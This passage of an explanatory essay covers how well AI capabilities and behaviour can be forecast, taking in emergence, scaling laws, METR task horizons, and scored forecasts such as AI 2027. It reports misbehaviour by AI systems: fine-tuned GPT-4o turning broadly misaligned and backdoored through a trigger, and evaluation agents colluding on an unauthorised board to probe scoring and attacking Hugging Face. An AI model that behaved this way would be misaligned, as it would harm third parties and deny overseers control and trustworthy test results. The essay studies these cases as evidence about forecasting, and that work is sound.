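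To check this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. On a longer test, even the small models got more sums exactly right than chance would explain. The team also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

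This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make success at the whole task easy to forecast. Customers need the whole task done correctly when one wrong line can make a program fail. On long tasks, a small error in the forecast of per-step accuracy causes a large error in the forecast of overall success. If developers expect 99% accuracy per step on a 100-step task, they should expect the model to succeed 37% of the time. If the accuracy turns out to be 98%, it will succeed only 13% of the time, and at 99.5% it will succeed 61% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the steps are independent, and real models correct some of their mistakes.

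Some jumps seem to be real under any measure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the stages in which it processes text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures change abruptly at the same point in training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

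### Why test scores still resist prediction

Better measures haven't solved the problem even for multiple-choice tests, which seem simple to score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve such tests. On one typical test, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, rose fairly reliably with computing power for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score depends on how that probability compares with the probabilities of the wrong answers on the list. Once the researchers made that comparison, the link with computing power was equally strong for only about 40% of the questions.

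Scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, developers would also need to forecast how the probability of each wrong answer changes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score, which had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 study, didn't restore the lost predictability.

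*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often a simple formula can link a model's loss to its performance on a task. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, performance jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The result can also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but went up and down in another's, though both teams had trained models on the same collection of text.

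A careful forecaster could probably do better than this record suggests. The record draws on two existing projects, and one trend appeared to be missing because the models in one project were too similar to each other. Averages across dozens of tests also follow clearer trends than single tests do. But an average is little help to a company that needs to forecast a specific ability, such as whether its next model could help someone make a weapon.

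An accurate forecast of a test score may still be a poor forecast of the ability the test is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that models sometimes see test questions during training and that trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can greatly change their scores.

### What small experiments can tell developers

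Lourie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small-scale experiments. They argue that earlier researchers often failed to find reliable scaling laws in small models because the models were poorly tuned. Developers have to choose settings such as how fast a model adjusts its parameters, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. The researchers couldn't see a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but after trying 256 they could fit an accurate one to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and use it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million.

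Beyond that range, the forecasts soon diverged. When the researchers fitted the law several times to different samples of their own experiments, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of *E*, the loss that remains at infinite scale. Errors here grow with distance from the data, much as they do in Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs.

Small experiments are therefore better for choosing between designs than for listing what a large model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues used them to compare two ways of arranging a model's layers, and reached the accepted answer for about the cost of training a handful of billion-parameter models. The field had originally taken almost three years to settle the question. The researchers rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. If so, a developer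 can improve a model by lowering its loss without knowing in advance which abilities it will gain.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Howe (2026) claims in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that developers can predict when some abilities will appear by monitoring a model's internal components during training. He studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", a model with this ability will predict "Lovelace" next. Earlier researchers had found that models first develop an internal component that reads the previous token, and that induction depends on it.

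Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared abruptly in all of them, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The component formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would acquire the ability first. Howe used half of the models to work out a forecast range about 300 steps wide, which was right for all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 20 new models with a different design or a different artificial language, and it was right for 19 of them.

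A forecaster who always guessed step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps for the original 30 models, so the method narrows a range that was already fairly small. It also depends on knowing what to look for. Howe built one artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The component then formed in ten models that he had prevented from learning induction, and all ten triggered false alarms. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

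These results come from models far smaller than commercial ones. In public models of up to a billion parameters, Howe found that the component again appeared before the ability, but he couldn't test the timing of individual forecasts because developers had published only one training run for each set-up. He doesn't claim that the method works for the largest models. Nobody knows the early signs of most dangerous abilities, and a company that trains one very expensive model can't calibrate its forecasts on 30 copies.

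### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems and brains, object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". They note that papers on language models mostly apply it to sudden jumps in scores, or to abilities that nobody deliberately trained. In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the whole system that still predicts its behaviour. The standard example is a fluid, whose flow engineers can predict from a few quantities, such as pressure and density, without following any molecule. The change from molecules to fluid needn't be abrupt.

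On this definition, emergence makes a system easier to forecast, because it justifies coarse-graining. A jump on an arithmetic test would count as emergence only if researchers also found a new and simpler organisation inside the model that explained the jump. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for forecasters because calling an ability "emergent" in the AI sense means that people failed to predict it with the methods they used. The ability may still have been predictable in principle.

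### Bad code and bad advice

Developers also need to know what a model will do with its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe a small change to a model that had effects almost nobody would have guessed. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws.

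According to Nature Asia's summary (2026) of the version later published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with human values) to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

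The insecure code alone doesn't explain this, because the broad misalignment didn't appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it could have run thousands of tests and found nothing wrong.

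The researchers hadn't been looking for the effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the *Nature* version, calls it "an unexpected phenomenon". Owain Evans, a co-author, reported that before publication the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those surveyed rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would have claimed they had expected the results.

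Researchers can now predict some of the details. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning, and used this to partly predict how misaligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. That suggests much of the original surprise came from ignorance. But they knew which effect to look for, and someone planning an unfamiliar kind of fine-tuning wouldn't. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science that can predict when a change to a model will cause misalignment, and why.

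### Behaviour too rare to show up in tests

Some kinds of behavior are so rare that developers are unlikely to see them before release. Suppose a company tests a model in 10,000 conversations and never sees it give instructions for making a poison. By the same arithmetic as for the Space Shuttle, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, that rate would allow up to 30,000 harmful answers daily.

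In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to get more information from a small test. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model would misbehave, rather than only recording whether it does. This probability can be measurable even when it is tiny. They then extrapolate from the questions with the highest probabilities to a much larger number of questions.

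In their formula, −ln *p* for the most dangerous question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

| Number of questions | −ln *p* for the most dangerous one | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the company could still use the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict that, among a million users, someone will probably ask a question that gets a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and found that the forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many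 questions as they had tested.

This is one of the more encouraging results on forecasting how models will behave, but the test questions have to resemble what real users will ask. Users trying to get around a model's safeguards will change their questions when the old ones stop working. Someone also has to think of the behaviour in advance to test for it. Before 2025, few developers would have thought to test whether a model fine-tuned on insecure code would advocate enslaving humanity.

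### 1,200 agents and a message board

Forecasting gets harder when many copies of a model act at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

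METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. OpenAI had intended the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

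Testing one agent at a time could easily have missed this. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to contact the others. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. But if 1,200 agents run together, the chance that at least one finds a way is about 70%. After that, the agents are no longer independent, because each can read what the others have found and copy it. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore gives the wrong answer, as it does for songs in Music Lab or the backup pumps at Three Mile Island. These are the kind of hidden interactions Perrow described, but between copies of AI models instead of valves and gauges.

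In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues had already listed collusion as one of the main ways groups of AI systems could go wrong. As with the Iberian blackout, people knew about the type of weakness but didn't anticipate the particular combination. OpenAI and other developers can now test agents in large groups, but they would still have to guess which tools, tasks and numbers of agents to combine, and testing 1,200 agents costs far more than testing one.

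None of these surprises involved recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better version of itself. GPT-3 learned addition during training, GPT-4o became misaligned because people fine-tuned it on bad examples, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while taking a test.

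## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The first people to forecast how fast AI would progress expected far too much. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. AI forecasts have had a reputation for overoptimism ever since, but most of those that researchers have scored in the past few years underestimated progress.

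### Four surprises in one tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the two groups barely changed each other's minds about threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the institute that ran the tournament reviewed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

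| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that and could amount to a single surprise counted four times.

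Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome for AI but further from it for clean energy.

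Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. These simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems).

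The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions, which covered the first few years, was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, which will test the forecasters over a somewhat longer period.

### One year ahead

A group with a much stronger interest in AI did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, about where things would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

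| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
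| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the best scores were 2% on FrontierMath and 55% on SWE-bench Verified.)

For all five benchmarks, the forecasts were closer to the result than a forecast of no change, though only slightly for SWE-bench Verified. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found that they often ignored the existing trend. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would attract scrutiny.

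The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the organisers gave them an old starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

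The participants were far from typical. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They still underestimated AI's commercial success, although enthusiasts might be expected to exaggerate it.

Some of the most confident forecasters also scored well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who work on scenarios in which AI transforms the world within a few years, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 respondents. The project suggests that, on a naive reading, good forecasts from a group whose median date for human-level machines is 2030 put us roughly on track for them by then. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the year about as well as those who expected them sooner, so the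 scores don't show which group has the right date. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that the tests measure only a small part of what human workers do.

### Experts overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

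A reader of that report pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible explanation, but not a very good one. It becomes more plausible when many companies test many models and people notice only the best result.

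Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

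Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

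Todd included his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI systems would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. Second, he added where he should have multiplied. If a score had risen from 2% to 4%, he expected it to rise later from 10% to 12% instead of doubling to 20%. People made the same mistake with Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution index.

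His ranking of the groups is less certain than his account of his own errors. Company leaders rarely give a probability or a precise test of whether a forecast came true, so their score depends on how generously one reads them, as it did for Clarke and Kurzweil. The comparison also covers only one period of fast progress, when any group that tends to expect more progress would have done better. If progress had slowed in 2025, the ranking would probably have been nearly reversed.

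### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed forecast of the period predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the forecast's numerical predictions with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both co-written *AI 2027*, raised this estimate to about 75% in July, when they had more data.

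At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its progress takes about 18 months. The events it sets in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, would instead happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them later still, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought companies would not be able to keep expanding their computing power and staff as quickly.

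Accuracy varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The largest correction was to how much AI tools sped up AI research, an effect the forecasters came to think they had overestimated in early 2025.

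The result also depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by subject before averaging, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, which are less flattering to them, and they published their calculations. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace, but those are much easier to grade generously. For example, the scenario describes AI agents as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, which could be true of a new technology in almost any year.

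Todd nevertheless ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since most others missed by more in the other direction. So far, we can check the scenario only for the years in which people still do most AI research, so its most distinctive claim, about what happens when they no longer do, remains untested.

### How long a task can an AI system complete?

Many forecasts of AI now start from METR's task horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures ability by task length because AI agents often have the knowledge for each step of a job but fail to string many steps together, and because the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will complete it.

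To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. A curve of this type is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% task horizon.

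In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, as Epoch AI notes. Those two numbers imply that *β* is 1, and the curve then gives:

| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

A model with a one-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily take over one-hour jobs. Epoch AI points out that real work often requires success rates of 95% or more. The last two rows are also only extrapolations of the curve. In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%.

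The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. The estimates for individual models were uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the newest models, because there were too few long tasks to test them on.

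### The case for continuing the line

People extrapolate the horizon because it has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. METR first estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tried different ways of handling errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in timing people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

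Such an error wouldn't change the growth rate, because doubling every task's human time doubles every model's horizon. An error that varied with task length would be more serious. If METR happened to time its best people on the hardest tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

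A forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026 and the target is a working month, or about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings away. Models would reach the target in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in autumn 2029 if it doubles every seven. Getting the starting horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move the 2028 date by only five months.

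Forecasters who trusted the trend have done fairly well, and some of their errors came from trusting it too little. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, describes one of her forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very rough, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 essay that attacked such extrapolations, now carries a note in which its author admits to apparently being wrong.

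A forecast of sudden acceleration was less accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded one kind of training, but horizons fell far short of that. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

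### Nine minutes or nine hours?

Even if the trend holds, it may be a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are very unlike real jobs. For example, METR scores these tasks automatically, which excludes work whose quality someone has to judge.

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the trend with new internal data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often their AI agents completed real tasks of different lengths. He estimated an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He then predicted the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, in which a five-point rise has gone with roughly a doubling of METR's 80% horizon.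 The predictions were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates from real tasks. *AI 2027* overestimated the horizons on real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from the prediction. METR's May measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October. Another part comes from how people time the tasks, because METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to a piece of software, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and adds that *AI 2027* had warned of such a gap.

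If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by only about 20 months, because 33 is about five doublings and each would take four months. The delay would grow if the gap widened. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the success rates from the company's November report. If we treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, we can fit METR's type of curve to them:

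| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are shaky because they lie far outside the range of the data, but they fit Naam's claim. Whether progress on real work is keeping up with progress on the benchmark may depend on how reliable the work needs agents to be.

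Both calculations assume that researchers kept giving agents the same kind of work. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to the news site Infobae (2026). These changes could overstate the improvement if researchers learn to pick jobs that agents do well, or understate it if they hand over harder jobs as agents improve. Success rates within the company also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

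METR's position is now closer to its critics'. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam may therefore be right that the benchmark exaggerates how useful models are today, but that doesn't establish that progress will be slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a heavily redacted METR report, also from November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running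 at very roughly twice its earlier pace.

### Dates, behaviour and effects

Benchmark scores and task horizons are measured quantities, and people who followed them closely forecast them fairly well a year ahead. Arrival dates have been harder to forecast. In the early 2020s, the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system was around mid-century. By 2023 it had moved to the early 2030s, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Such a large change suggests that the earlier forecasts were poor, but it doesn't show that the new date is right. Some prominent forecasters brought their own dates forward again in November 2026, and Zvi thinks many of them should have done so months earlier (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

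In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a much later date than Metaculus. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. Under the panel's definition, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a set of tests, including assembling a model car. Much of the 18-year gap may come from these different definitions, and nobody can score either date yet.

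Forecasts of narrower achievements can sometimes be checked, and those for mathematics were far too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Clay problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, and doing so could take years, but Todd reports that by October AI systems had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

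Very few forecasts of how AI systems will behave have been scored. The closest questions in the AI Digest survey were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, though three questions are too few to prove much. The ratings also describe what a model could do or help someone do, so they don't forecast what it will do when it has a choice, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

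Forecasts of AI's effects were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The same respondents who underestimated revenue expected the number of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem to quadruple, and a forecast of no change would have been about eight times closer. Revenue continued to exceed forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would be at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

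These revenues are a market indicator, and they grew faster than most enthusiasts expected. That complicates a common account of the dispute. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. High sales are compatible with Naam's figures, because customers may pay for agents that fail often if checking their work takes less time than doing it.

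AI has had only small effects on the wider economy so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected it to make little difference to GDP and employment by now, and he considers that forecast correct. Anyone who assumed no change would have made the same forecast, so it is little evidence that these forecasters could predict when a large change would begin.

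## What would recursive self-improvement add to the difficulty?

Almost every AI forecast scored so far covers a period when people did most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over that work, the pace of progress will depend on how good the systems already are, and forecasters have no record from such a period to learn from.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*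 (2026), he used it for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not for changes that only make it better at its tasks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of recursive self-improvement can run through a whole company, including its human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so no machine has to rewrite its own code. The paper also warns that AI doing a growing share of research work doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

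In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that our existing models of the world, and forecasts based on them, would stop working once superhuman intelligence arrived, a point he called the Singularity. He knew the problem from writing novels, because an author can't realistically describe the thoughts of a character far more intelligent than the author. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

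Yudkowsky's version is less sweeping. He uses "Vingean uncertainty" to describe the position of someone who can't predict a smarter agent's moves but may be able to predict that it will win. For example, a weak chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how, and against an even stronger opponent the result would be more certain and the moves harder to guess. Predicting the result requires knowing the agent's goal, which the rules of chess supply. An AI system's goal may be harder to know, since developers have often been surprised by what their language models do.

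### A small number that decides the date

Let *A* stand for how good AI systems are at improving AI, and suppose that the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. A simple model of the feedback is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+*ε*),

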